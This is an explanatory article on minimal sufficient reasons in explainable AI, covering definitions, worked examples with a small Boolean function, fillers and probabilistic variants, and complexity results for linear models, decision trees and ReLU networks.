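# Minimal sufficient reasons: explaining a prediction by the smallest set of inputs that fixes it

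## What is a minimal sufficient reason?

A sufficient reason for a prediction is a part of the input that fixes the prediction, whatever values the rest of the input takes. The idea belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, a branch of machine learning research that tries to show why a trained model gives the outputs it does. The models are mostly classifiers, which assign each input one class from a fixed list, such as spam and not spam, admit and reject, or the ten digits. Each input is a list of features, which might be an applicant's age and income, the words of a film review or the pixels of an image.

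Most work on sufficient reasons is local, meaning that it explains one prediction for one input, and post-hoc, meaning that it explains a trained model without changing it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that lets a machine decide which papers to accept. An author might learn that the machine rejected a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. These two facts are a sufficient reason for the rejection because nothing else about the paper could have changed the decision. A contrastive or counterfactual explanation would instead give the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, such as a better motivation and two fewer formulas.

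To make this exact, write the classifier as f and the input as x = (x1, …, xn). Choose a subset S of the n features. Take any other input z and build the mixed input (x_S; z), which has the values of x on the features in S and the values of z on the left-out features. In the notation of Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, S is a sufficient reason for the prediction f(x) if

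f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z.

A single z that changes the prediction disqualifies S, however odd that z may be. (Which inputs z should range over is a choice with large consequences. Some variants admit only inputs near x, or random ones, or one blank filler.)

The set of all features always passes this test, because the mixed input is then x itself. Adding features to a sufficient reason also keeps it sufficient, because it can only reduce the mixed inputs that need to be checked. So every prediction has a sufficient reason, and usually a great many. Size matters because most of them contain unnecessary features.

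### A worked example

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, draw the following function both as a logical circuit and as a tiny neural network:

Φ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3).

Each feature is 0 or 1. Φ returns 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x3 is 0. At the input (1, 1, 0) both conditions hold, so Φ returns 1. Three features have eight subsets, few enough to check by hand.

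| Features held fixed | Mixed inputs to check | One that turns the output to 0 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | (0, 0, 1) | no |
| x1 | 4 | (1, 0, 1) | no |
| x2 | 4 | (0, 1, 1) | no |
| x3 | 4 | none | yes |
| x1, x2 | 2 | none | yes |
| x1, x3 | 2 | none | yes |
| x2, x3 | 2 | none | yes |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | none | yes |

Five subsets are sufficient. Three of them, {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} and the whole input, contain x3 and features that aren't needed. The other two, {x3} and {x1, x2}, are subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature would make them insufficient. Only {x3} is also the smallest, meaning that no sufficient reason has fewer features. A smallest reason is always subset-minimal, since otherwise one could remove a feature and get a smaller one. But not every subset-minimal reason is smallest, as {x1, x2} shows.

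The two properties are also checked differently. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) observes that if a sufficient reason is not subset-minimal, some single feature can be removed and the rest will still be sufficient. Trying the deletions one at a time is therefore enough to check subset-minimality. No such local check exists for whether a reason is the smallest. For example, deleting x3 first from the whole input (1, 1, 0) leaves {x1, x2}. Every further deletion fails, even though there is another reason with only one feature.

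The same thing happens with classifiers other than Φ. PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons*, a page in the manual of a software library, gives an example with a small random forest, a classifier that takes a majority vote among decision trees. For the input (0, 1, 0, 0), one of the library's routines returns the subset {x1, x3} and another returns {x4}. Both subsets are subset-minimal, and either one is enough to fix the forest's prediction.

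The subsets {x3} and {x1, x2} have no feature in common, so two people could explain the same output of Φ using entirely different features and both be right. Asking for the smallest reason removes the ambiguity here but not in general, because several reasons can tie for smallest. Wäldchen and colleagues also consider a function that checks whether a string of eight bits contains three zeros in a row. The string 01000010 has four zeros in the middle, so it has two smallest reasons, the first three of those zeros and the last three.

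A real classifier can have far more minimal reasons for a single decision. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, examined a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 subset-minimal reasons. Even minimal reasons can be long. The two shortest contained nine votes each, more than half of the record, and no other decision of this classifier had a shorter one.

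### Subsets and weights

Many better-known methods give each feature a weight instead of selecting a subset. The weights add up to the difference between the prediction and some reference value. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, are the standard example. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. For Φ at (1, 1, 0), with unknown features taking random values, the weights are 5/24 for x3 and 2/24 each for x1 and x2. Their sum is 3/8, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average output of 5/8. The weights rank the features sensibly, but they don't show that x3 settles the output alone, or that x1 and x2 settle it only together.

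Shapley values carry information that a minimal sufficient subset lacks. In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) describe a toy model that checks a film review for three phrases in order and returns the score for the first one it finds: 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice" and 0.6 for "good". If it finds none, it returns 0. The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. Its minimal sufficient subset, which they test by removing the other words, is "nice" alone, while the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". Leaving "good" out of the subset is correct because it doesn't affect the score when "nice" is present. Giving it weight is also correct, since the review would still have scored 0.6 if "nice" had been missing. Camburu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of method have different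 targets, and that comparing them as if there were a single right answer is unfair to one of them.

### Where the names come from

Minimal sufficient reasons are based on prime implicants, which W. V. Quine and E. J. McCluskey used in the 1950s to simplify logical formulas. An implicant of a formula is a set of conditions, joined by "and", that guarantees that the formula is true. It is prime if dropping any condition destroys the guarantee. Φ has exactly two prime implicants, "x1 and x2 are both 1" and "x3 is 0". The input (1, 1, 0) meets both, so it has two subset-minimal reasons. The input (0, 1, 0) meets only "x3 is 0", so it has only one. For an input that Φ maps to 0, the reasons come from the prime implicants of NOT Φ.

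Shih and colleagues used this idea to explain classifiers in 2018, calling the result a prime implicant explanation. They worked with Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the features, and first converted each into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that gives the same answers. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same explanations through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the prediction is the observation and the feature values are the hypotheses. Their method works with any model that can be written as constraints for an automatic solver, and they tried it on neural networks. The term "abductive explanation" comes from this line of work. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind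 Decisions*, renamed the prime implicant explanation a "sufficient reason" to set it beside the necessary and complete reasons that they also defined.

Researchers still use different terms. Darwiche and Hirth require a sufficient reason to be minimal, while Barceló and colleagues count any subset that passes the test, as in the formula above. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) calls a sufficient subset with superfluous features a "weak" abductive explanation. The phrase "minimal sufficient reason" also has two current meanings.

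| Source | Any sufficient subset | Subset-minimal | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwiche and Hirth | – | sufficient reason | – |
| Barceló and colleagues | sufficient reason | – | minimum sufficient reason |
| *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* | sufficient reason | minimal sufficient reason | minimum sufficient reason |
| PyXAI | – | sufficient reason | minimal sufficient reason |
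| Izza and colleagues | weak abductive explanation | abductive explanation | – |

### Is the smallest reason the best one?

Barceló and colleagues argue that a sufficient reason is more informative about the model's decision when it has fewer features. If all n features are binary, a reason with k features fixes the prediction for 2^(n−k) inputs. In the example, {x3} fixes the prediction for four of the eight inputs, and {x1, x2} fixes it for two. The whole input fixes it for only one, so using it as an explanation just restates that this input gets this output.

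There is also some evidence about people, though less than the frequency of the claim would suggest. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a study in which participants saw a shorter and a longer explanation of how a program had scheduled two meetings, then chose which was easier to understand and which they would rather share with others. They favoured the shorter one, and more strongly when the difference in length was larger. This measures preference, and the explanations were not about classifiers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, measured something closer to understanding. Their anchors are rules that are sufficient with high probability, and people who saw them predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs with less effort and higher precision than people who saw linear explanations or none. But this study compared rules with weights,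 and neither study compares a smallest reason with a subset-minimal one that is a feature or two longer. That comparison is the one that matters for deciding whether finding a smallest reason is worth the extra computation.

For vision models, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that explanations with one or two concepts each applied to more images than those with three or more. This is partly expected, because an image meets two conditions more easily than five. But it also fits the view that a short reason is more likely to capture a regular pattern in the model than an accident of one input.

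None of this shows that the smallest of several reasons is the most informative. Darwiche and Hirth give an example that ought to worry anyone who plans to report just one. An imaginary college admits applicants by five features: passing the entrance exam (E), applying for the first time (F), good grades (G), work experience (W) and coming from a rich hometown (R). The last is a protected feature, one on which the decision ought not to depend. Robin has all five and gets in. Scott has all but F, because he has applied before, and also gets in. Their subset-minimal reasons are as follows, with "not F" for a repeat application:

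- Robin: {E, G, R}, {E, R, W}, {G, R, W}, {E, F, G}, {E, F, W}
- Scott: {E, G, R}, {E, R, W}, {E, R, not F}, {G, R, W}

All of Scott's reasons contain R, so the college would have rejected him had he come from a poorer town. Two of Robin's reasons omit R, so the college would have admitted Robin regardless of hometown. But {E, G, R} appears in both lists, and someone who sees only that reason cannot tell whether the applicant's hometown changed the decision. Someone who sees only {E, F, G} for Robin cannot tell that the classifier ever uses hometowns. Size doesn't distinguish the reasons either, since all nine entries in the two lists have three features.

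A small subset can also hide part of the computation. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that adds up the opinions in a beer review about appearance, smell and taste. A review with an "amazing" appearance, a "good" smell and a "bad" taste gets the full score of 1, because the smell and the taste cancel out. With the other words masked, "amazing" and "appearance" still yield 1, so they form the minimal sufficient subset. This subset doesn't show the cancellation, though a user may well want to know about the bad taste.

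For numeric features, the number of features in a reason is a poor measure of how general it is. A reason that fixes a patient's weight at 90 kg and height at 1.82 m does not cover a patient who is 1.81 m tall. Izza and colleagues therefore let each feature in a reason range over an interval, as wide as possible without changing the prediction, and look for the reason that covers the largest part of the input space. By this measure, a reason with fewer features is not always more general. For example, a reason that restricts one feature to a tenth of its range covers a tenth of the input space, while a reason that restricts two features to half of their ranges covers a quarter.

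*On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022) also proves that one input can have exponentially many smallest reasons, even when the classifier is a single decision tree, and calls one of them alone "often not informative enough". It proposes using the user's preferences to choose a reason, for instance by excluding features the user cannot understand or act on, or by giving each feature a weight and preferring reasons with a lower total. Choosing a smallest reason is the special case in which all features have the same weight. That seems a fair default when nothing is known about the user, but not much more.

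### How to talk about the difficulty of finding one

Checking eight subsets by hand is easy, but 20 features have about a million subsets, and 100 have about 10^30. Computer scientists measure difficulty by how the work grows with the size of the problem. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Trying all 2^n subsets does not run in polynomial time. The theory is mostly about yes-or-no questions, so "find the smallest sufficient reason" becomes "does this input have a sufficient reason with at most k features?" Anyone who could find the smallest reason quickly could also answer this question quickly, so if the question is hard, finding the smallest reason is hard too.

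NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that one can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find. "Can the prediction change while the features in S stay fixed?" is in NP, because a single z that changes the prediction is a proof, and checking it means running the classifier once. "Is S a sufficient reason?" is the same question with "yes" and "no" swapped, so it is in coNP, the class of questions for which every "no" has such a proof. A "yes" to this question is a claim about every z, and in general nobody knows a short way to prove one.

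A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for everything in NP. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists, so theorems in this area usually include the condition "unless P = NP", where P is the class of questions that some method answers in polynomial time. Hardness concerns the worst case, so a solver may still be fast on many of the inputs that arise in practice.

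Some problems appear to lie outside both NP and coNP. To classify them, theorists use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question of a given class in one step. One example is the question of whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k features. The subset itself would be a proof of "yes", but checking that it is sufficient is a coNP question. An oracle for NP makes this check in one step by determining whether some z changes the prediction. The problems that are in NP given such an oracle form the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is strictly larger than NP. In papers on practical methods, such as the work of Ignatiev and colleagues, an oracle is a real solver, and every question put to it takes time.

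## What values should the left-out features take?

Testing whether a subset is sufficient requires filling in the features outside it, because most classifiers cannot run on an input with gaps. An image model, for example, needs a number for every pixel. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort the existing methods into three groups. Baseline methods insert one fixed value, robust methods cover every value in some range, and probabilistic methods draw values at random. The same subset can pass one of these tests and fail another, so calling it sufficient means little unless one also says which test was used.

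### One fixed filler

Choose a filler input z in advance. S is a baseline sufficient reason if

f(x_S; z) = f(x) for that one z.

This test requires one run of the model and works with any model, but its guarantee covers only the one mixed input tested.

For the function Φ = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) at the input (1, 1, 0), the smallest reason depends on the filler. If the filler is all zeros, the smallest reason is the empty set, because x3 = 0 is enough to make Φ return 1 with no features fixed. With the filler (0, 0, 1), the smallest reason is {x3}, as in the test over all values. With (0, 1, 1), {x1} also passes, because the filler already sets x2 to 1.

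Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, replace each left-out feature with its average over the data. They require the class to stay the same and the model's confidence to stay above a set threshold. They also tried drawing each missing value from that feature's own distribution, which changed the predictions by roughly as much as the average did, but takes more computation and can give a different answer on each run. Zeros changed the predictions more, which suggests that a zero carries information of its own. Carter and colleagues want a filler that leads to no noteworthy decision by itself. If the average input already gets the class in question, their method returns no subset.

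For text, the special MASK token is a natural choice, because many language models train on sentences in which it hides some of the words. Images have no similar value. In MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, zero means black, the colour of the background, so setting a left-out pixel to zero erases any ink there instead of leaving the pixel unknown.

The filler also limits what an explanation can contain. If a feature equals the filler, fixing it changes nothing, so it cannot belong to a subset-minimal reason. For white digits on a black background, a black filler keeps every black pixel out of such a reason, even though the absence of strokes helps distinguish a 3 from an 8.

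### Every value in a range

S is a robust sufficient reason over a range R if

f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z in R.

The strictest version sets R to the whole input space, which is the original definition of a sufficient reason. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses this version for neural networks, letting each left-out feature take any value between its lower and upper limits. A weaker version allows only inputs within a distance ε of x. Under the most common distance measure, no left-out feature may change by more than ε.

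An input this close to x that gets a different prediction is called an adversarial example. So S passes the weaker test exactly when every adversarial example changes at least one feature in S. Marques-Silva (2024) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability* that this lets researchers use existing tools for checking adversarial robustness. These tools, called verifiers, either prove that a network's output cannot change over a stated range of inputs or find an input where it does.

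Within R the guarantee has no exceptions, but the reasons can be large. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart, such as 1 and 3, and computed subset-minimal reasons over all pixel values. The average size ranged from 46.4% to 80.3% of the 784 pixels, with a mean of 63.92%, or about 500 pixels. The pixels in the reasons for a 1 did not trace the digit. The shape of a 1 often fits inside the shape of a 3, so a reason for "1" has to fix many empty pixels to rule out the extra strokes of a 3. Such a reason is logically correct, but a person learns little from looking at 500 pixels. Shorter reasons may exist, because no search for a smallest one finished within an hour.

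Restricting the range does not always make the reasons short. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) set ε to 0.05 on MNIST, a twentieth of the usual range from black to white. Their final reasons averaged 224 pixels for one network and 114 for another. On images of traffic signs, with ε at 0.01, the averages were 333 and 322. These averages exclude images whose prediction no change within ε could alter. The smallest reason for such an image is the empty set, which is correct but doesn't show what the network used. A small ε can therefore produce reasons that are too large to read for some images and empty for others. The user also has to justify the choice of ε.

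*EXP-CAM* (2025) compares its masks with robust reasons for MNIST digits. The robust reasons cover large connected regions of the digit, while the masks keep only 1–2% of the pixels, about 8 to 16, and still preserve the class and the confidence. The paper concludes that its explanations are "sharper" and "more faithful". But there is no proof that the masks preserve the class for every value of the left-out pixels. A subset that has to meet a weaker requirement can be smaller, so the difference in size doesn't show which explanation is more faithful.

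### Random values

For the probabilistic version, choose a distribution D over inputs and a threshold δ between 0 and 1. S is a probabilistic sufficient reason if

Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S] ≥ δ, with z drawn from D.

This means that at least a share δ of random inputs that agree with x on S get the same prediction as x. Wäldchen and colleagues draw z uniformly from all inputs. Anchors, the rule-finding method of Ribeiro and colleagues, draws altered versions of x from its neighbourhood. Notation varies between papers. Bassan, Eliav and Gur write the threshold as 1 − δ. *MAnchors* (2025), which describes a faster version of Anchors, writes it as τ and uses δ for the chance that the returned rule fails to meet the threshold.

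For Φ at (1, 1, 0), let each feature be 0 or 1 with equal probability. With nothing fixed, five of the eight inputs give 1, so the probability is 5/8. Fixing x1 leaves four inputs, of which only (1, 0, 1) gives 0, so the probability rises to 3/4. Fixing x2 has the same effect. Fixing x3 alone, or x1 and x2 together, raises it to 1. The answer then depends on δ:

| Threshold δ | Subset-minimal reasons | Smallest reasons |
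|---|---|---|
| up to 5/8 | the empty set | the empty set |
| above 5/8, up to 3/4 | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} |
| above 3/4, up to 1 | {x3}, {x1, x2} | {x3} |

At δ = 0.7 each of the three features is a sufficient reason on its own, although x3 guarantees the output and the other two only make it more likely. At δ = 0.6 the empty set is sufficient, because Φ returns 1 with probability above 0.6 when no features are fixed. Even at δ = 0.95, the empty set is a sufficient reason for a class that a classifier gives to 96% of all inputs. If the features are discrete and D gives every input nonzero probability, the test at δ = 1 is the same as the robust one, which requires the prediction to hold for every value of the left-out features.

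Reasons can be much shorter if they don't have to guarantee the prediction. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, explained a classifier for census records with 11 features. They found by brute force that the smallest reasons that guaranteed the prediction had 4.3 features on average (39% of the record), while two features (18%) were enough for an average probability of 0.95.

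Adding a feature to a sufficient reason can now make it insufficient. Take the input (0, 1, 0), for which Φ also returns 1. With nothing fixed, the probability of a 1 is 5/8. Fixing x1 at 0 makes the output depend on x3 alone, and the probability falls to 1/2. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues identify this lack of monotonicity as one reason even subset-minimal reasons become hard to compute. The baseline test has the same problem. For this input and the filler (1, 1, 1), the empty set passes but {x1} fails.

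The probability also doesn't reflect how confident the model is, since a prediction that barely crosses the decision threshold counts as much as a near-certain one. Wang and colleagues therefore look for subsets that keep the model's average score high, which also puts a lower bound on the probability. If the class changes below a score of T, the average score is E and no score exceeds U, the probability of keeping the class is greater than (E − T)/(U − T). For example, an average score of 0.9 with T = 0.5 and U = 1 guarantees a probability above 0.8.

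### Is a guarantee over all values too strict?

Wäldchen and colleagues argue that it often is, especially for images. An attacker can often change a classifier's output by altering one small region, for example with an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to fool the model. If a patch in some region flips the prediction, any subset with no pixel in that region fails the test, because the left-out pixels can take the patch's values. A sufficient reason must therefore include at least one pixel from every region where a patch works, and probably more, since a patch may still work with a pixel missing. If patches work almost anywhere, the reason has to spread over most of the image, even if the object is small. It then reveals more about the model's weakness to patches than about the object that led to the prediction. Wäldchen and colleagues add that many practical methods already vary the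 left-out features at random, so the probabilistic definition describes what those methods are meant to compute.

A defender of the strict definition can reply that the large reason is accurate, because the object's pixels don't fix the output. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, illustrate why this can matter with two friends who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank approves Bessie and rejects Clive, and gives both the same explanation: an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50K and 70K. If those two facts were sufficient for approval whatever an applicant's other details, Clive would have got the loan too. With a probabilistic reason at δ = 0.95, up to one in twenty applicants who match Bessie on those facts could still be rejected. Clive could also be rejected under a reason restricted to a distance ε, because his other details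 may differ from Bessie's by more than ε.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) reports a real case of this kind in a model that classifies animals. Anchors used four facts to explain why the model classified a pit viper as a reptile: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A reason with a complete guarantee needed six facts, including a tail and no legs.

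The same study checked Anchors' rules on five datasets against every possible input. On two of the datasets, more than 99% of the rules had an exception, and on two others more than 80% did. These percentages are weaker evidence against Anchors than they seem, because its rules are only meant to hold with high probability and many of the exceptions may be inputs that never occur. The toad is stronger evidence because it was in the data.

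A complete guarantee also doesn't depend on D. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev warn that training data may misrepresent the inputs a system will receive, and that those inputs may change over time. A reason that holds with probability 0.99 under last year's data may hold less often under this year's, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Yet Marques-Silva, a leading advocate of exact explanations, concedes that they can be far too large for people to understand, and that many of the inputs they cover are unrealistic. The argument from patches is strong for images that a person is meant to look at, but much weaker for a loan application with a dozen fields, where a complete guarantee may require only two or three extra features.

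### Independent and conditional sampling

Using the probabilistic definition also requires deciding whether the random values should depend on the fixed ones. Independent sampling draws each left-out feature without regard to the features in S. Conditional sampling draws the left-out features from values that tend to occur with x_S in the data. The formula covers both, because the condition z_S = x_S has no effect on the other features when all features are independent under D.

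Independent and conditional sampling can disagree even on Φ. Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and that x3 is an independent coin toss. If we fix x1 = 1 and sample the other features independently, x2 is 0 half the time and the probability of a 1 is 3/4, as before. But half of these test inputs have x2 = 0, which never occurs in the data when x1 = 1. Conditional sampling always sets x2 to 1, so the probability is 1 and {x1} becomes a sufficient reason even at δ = 1.

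Conditional sampling avoids impossible inputs, but it also gives a feature credit for what it reveals about other features. Suppose we add a fourth feature, x4, that Φ never uses but that always equals x3 in the data. Fixing x4 at 0 guarantees that x3 is 0, so {x4} passes the conditional test with probability 1, whereas independent sampling would leave the probability at 5/8. The conditional result is a good answer for someone who wants to predict the output from partial information, but it is wrong for someone who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

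Conditional sampling is also harder to do. The simplest way is to keep only the rows of a dataset that agree with x on S. As S grows, fewer rows remain, and once x is the only one left, the probability is 1 whatever the model predicts elsewhere. Wang and colleagues instead trained a probabilistic circuit, a model of the data that can quickly generate samples matching any fixed features.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to check Anchors on a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 5s. The target probability was 0.95, but under the circuit's distribution Anchors' subsets averaged only 0.66 over 50 images. When they used the circuit to choose subsets of the same size, the probability reached 0.86, and ten pixels were enough for 0.99. But on the census records, Anchors' subsets averaged 0.98. The choice of distribution mattered more for the images, perhaps because neighbouring pixels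 depend strongly on one another. All these probabilities are calculated from the circuit, so they are wrong if it models the data badly.

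## How hard is it to find the smallest sufficient reason?

Finding the smallest sufficient reason involves checking whether a given subset of features fixes the prediction, and searching the 2^n subsets of n features for the smallest one that does. Depending on the model, either task can be hard while the other is easy. Below, all features are 0 or 1 unless stated otherwise, and a sufficient reason must hold for every value of the left-out features.

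### Checking a single subset

Checking can be hard even for the empty set. Take a logical formula φ with variables z1, …, zn. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of 0s and 1s makes it true. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is the best-known NP-complete problem, SAT. Now add one feature t and define the classifier

f(z, t) = φ(z) AND t.

The input to explain has t = 0 and, say, every z set to 0. The prediction is 0 because t is 0. The empty set is a sufficient reason for this prediction exactly when f returns 0 on every input. This happens exactly when φ is unsatisfiable, because f(z, 1) = 1 if some z makes φ true, and f never returns 1 if none does.

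For example, let φ be (z1 OR z2) AND NOT z1. Setting z1 = 0 and z2 = 1 makes φ true, so the input (0, 1, 1) changes the prediction and the empty set is not sufficient. Adding "AND NOT z2" makes φ unsatisfiable, so the empty set becomes sufficient.

With a fast method for checking subsets, we could therefore solve SAT quickly by building f, checking the empty set and reversing the answer. This makes checking coNP-hard for any kind of model that can compute arbitrary formulas. Finding the smallest reason is also hard. Fixing t at 0 always guarantees the prediction, so {t} is sufficient whatever φ is. The smallest reason therefore has no features if φ is unsatisfiable and one if it is satisfiable, so distinguishing these two sizes is enough to solve SAT.

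Neural networks can compute arbitrary formulas. Barceló and colleagues prove this for networks built from ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and a constant and replace a negative result with 0. In symbols, ReLU(v) = max(0, v). On inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT x, and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes x1 AND x2. OR follows from these two. The function Φ = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3), for instance, needs four units:

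- a = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- b = ReLU(1 − a)
- c = ReLU(b + x3 − 1)
- output = ReLU(1 − c)

At (1, 1, 0) the units give a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 and an output of 1. At (0, 0, 1) they give a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and an output of 0. The network's size grows only in proportion to the formula's length, so the translation takes polynomial time. The hardness results hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so the difficulty doesn't come from depth.

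### Linear models, decision trees and networks

Barceló and colleagues determined the difficulty of both tasks for three kinds of model:

| Model | Is this subset sufficient? | Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

**Linear models.** A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and returns 1 if the total is at least 0. With weights (4, 3, 2, 1), bias −5 and input (1, 1, 1, 1), the total is 10 − 5 = 5, so the prediction is 1. The worst value of one feature does not depend on the values of the others, so we can check a subset with a single mixed input that gives every left-out feature its worst value. All the weights here are positive, so the worst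 value is always 0, and a subset is sufficient if its weights add up to at least 5.

To find a smallest reason, rank the features by weight and add them from the top until the subset passes. The top feature alone has a weight of 4 and fails. The top two have 7 and pass, so {x1, x2} is a smallest sufficient reason. No other single feature could have passed, because none has a larger weight than x1. (Three other pairs also reach 5, so {x1, x2} is one of four smallest reasons.)

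With negative weights, features must be ranked by how far the total would fall if each moved from its present value to its worst one. A feature with weight −5 and value 0 ranks high, because changing it to 1 lowers the total by 5. A feature with weight −2 and value 1 is already at its worst, so we never need to fix it. Barceló and colleagues use an exchange argument to prove that the ranking works. Replacing a feature in a subset with a higher-ranked one from outside never lowers the worst-case total, so if any k features are sufficient, the top k are too.

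Deleting features in an arbitrary order can still miss the smallest reason, as it did for Φ. For example, if the bias is −6, deleting x1 first leaves the subset-minimal reason {x2, x3, x4}, although the smaller set {x1, x2} is also sufficient.

**Decision trees.** A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. To check whether S is sufficient, we follow only the branch that matches x at each node that tests a feature in S, and both branches at every other node. S is sufficient if every leaf we reach has the same class as x. This check takes time at most proportional to the size of the tree.

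This makes it easy to find one subset-minimal reason. The procedure starts with the whole input and goes through the features once, removing each one if the rest still pass the check. One round is enough because a removal that fails would also fail later, when fewer features are fixed and the check covers more mixed inputs. For n features, the procedure needs n checks.

To find the smallest reason, we can list, for each leaf whose class differs from that of x, the features on which the path to that leaf disagrees with x. A sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from each list, since otherwise some input could match x on every feature in the reason and still reach that leaf. The smallest reason is therefore the smallest set that contains a feature from every list. Finding such a set is, in general, the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

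Barceló and colleagues use graphs to prove that trees can express hard versions of the problem. Consider a graph whose points are connected by arrows that never form a cycle. A dominating set is a set of points such that every point outside it has an arrow coming from a point inside it. Finding the smallest dominating set in such a graph is NP-hard. For example, suppose there are five points, with arrows from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, 4 and 5. Give each point a feature, let the input be all 1s, and build a tree that tests the features in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The tree continues as long as the values are 1, and returns 1 if all five are. At the first 0, it tests the features of the points with an arrow to that point and returns 1 if any of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

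The leaves that return 0 give the lists {1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}. The set {1, 2} contains at least one feature from each list, and it is also the smallest dominating set. If the deletion procedure removes feature 2 first, it must keep the other four features. The result, {1, 3, 4, 5}, is subset-minimal but twice as large as the smallest sufficient reason. With 100 points after point 2 instead of three, removing feature 2 first would give a reason with 101 features where two are enough.

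For decision trees, the problem is in NP because a computer can quickly check whether a proposed subset is small enough and sufficient. The hardness also depends on letting k, the limit on subset size, grow. Trying all 161,700 subsets of three features out of 100 takes a computer little time, but the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit have about 2 × 10^22 subsets of size ten, which is too many to try one by one.

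**ReLU networks.** Both tasks are hard for ReLU networks. The smallest-reason question is whether there is a subset S of at most k features such that, for every z, f(x_S; z) = f(x). This question belongs to Σ₂ᵖ because that class, defined earlier through an oracle, is also the class of questions with the form "there is", then "for every", then a quick check.

Barceló and colleagues show that the question is as hard as anything in Σ₂ᵖ by starting from a problem that Christopher Umans had proved hard for this class. Umans's problem involves a formula that is an OR of several terms, each of which is an AND of conditions. The task is to decide whether at most k conditions from the last term are enough to guarantee that the whole formula is true.

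This is nearly the smallest-reason question, but a network's input has a value for every variable, including those the chosen term does not mention, and these extra values can change the answer. For Φ, the term "x1 AND x2" and k = 1, the answer to Umans's question is no, because neither x1 = 1 nor x2 = 1 guarantees Φ alone. An input for the network must also give x3 a value. If we choose 0, the input is (1, 1, 0), which has the one-feature sufficient reason {x3}, so the answer changes to yes.

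The remedy is to make outside variables too expensive to use. Replace x3 with k + 1 copies, here two, and require one version of the formula for each copy:

Φ′ = ((x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3a) AND ((x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3b).

Fixing x3a at 0 now guarantees only the first half, and no single feature guarantees both. In general, a subset of at most k features can contain copies from at most k of the k + 1 versions. In at least one version, then, the only fixed features are from the chosen term, and these must guarantee the formula on their own. So the enlarged formula has a sufficient reason with at most k features exactly when the answer to Umans's question is yes. A ReLU network can compute the enlarged formula, which completes the proof.

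### Other inputs, fillers and models

Three papers extend these results. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) covers continuous features and fixed fillers. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) covers ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) covers models that add up one curve per feature.

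| Setting | Checking one subset | Reason with at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, continuous features | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| ReLU network, one fixed filler | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of decision trees or of linear models | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
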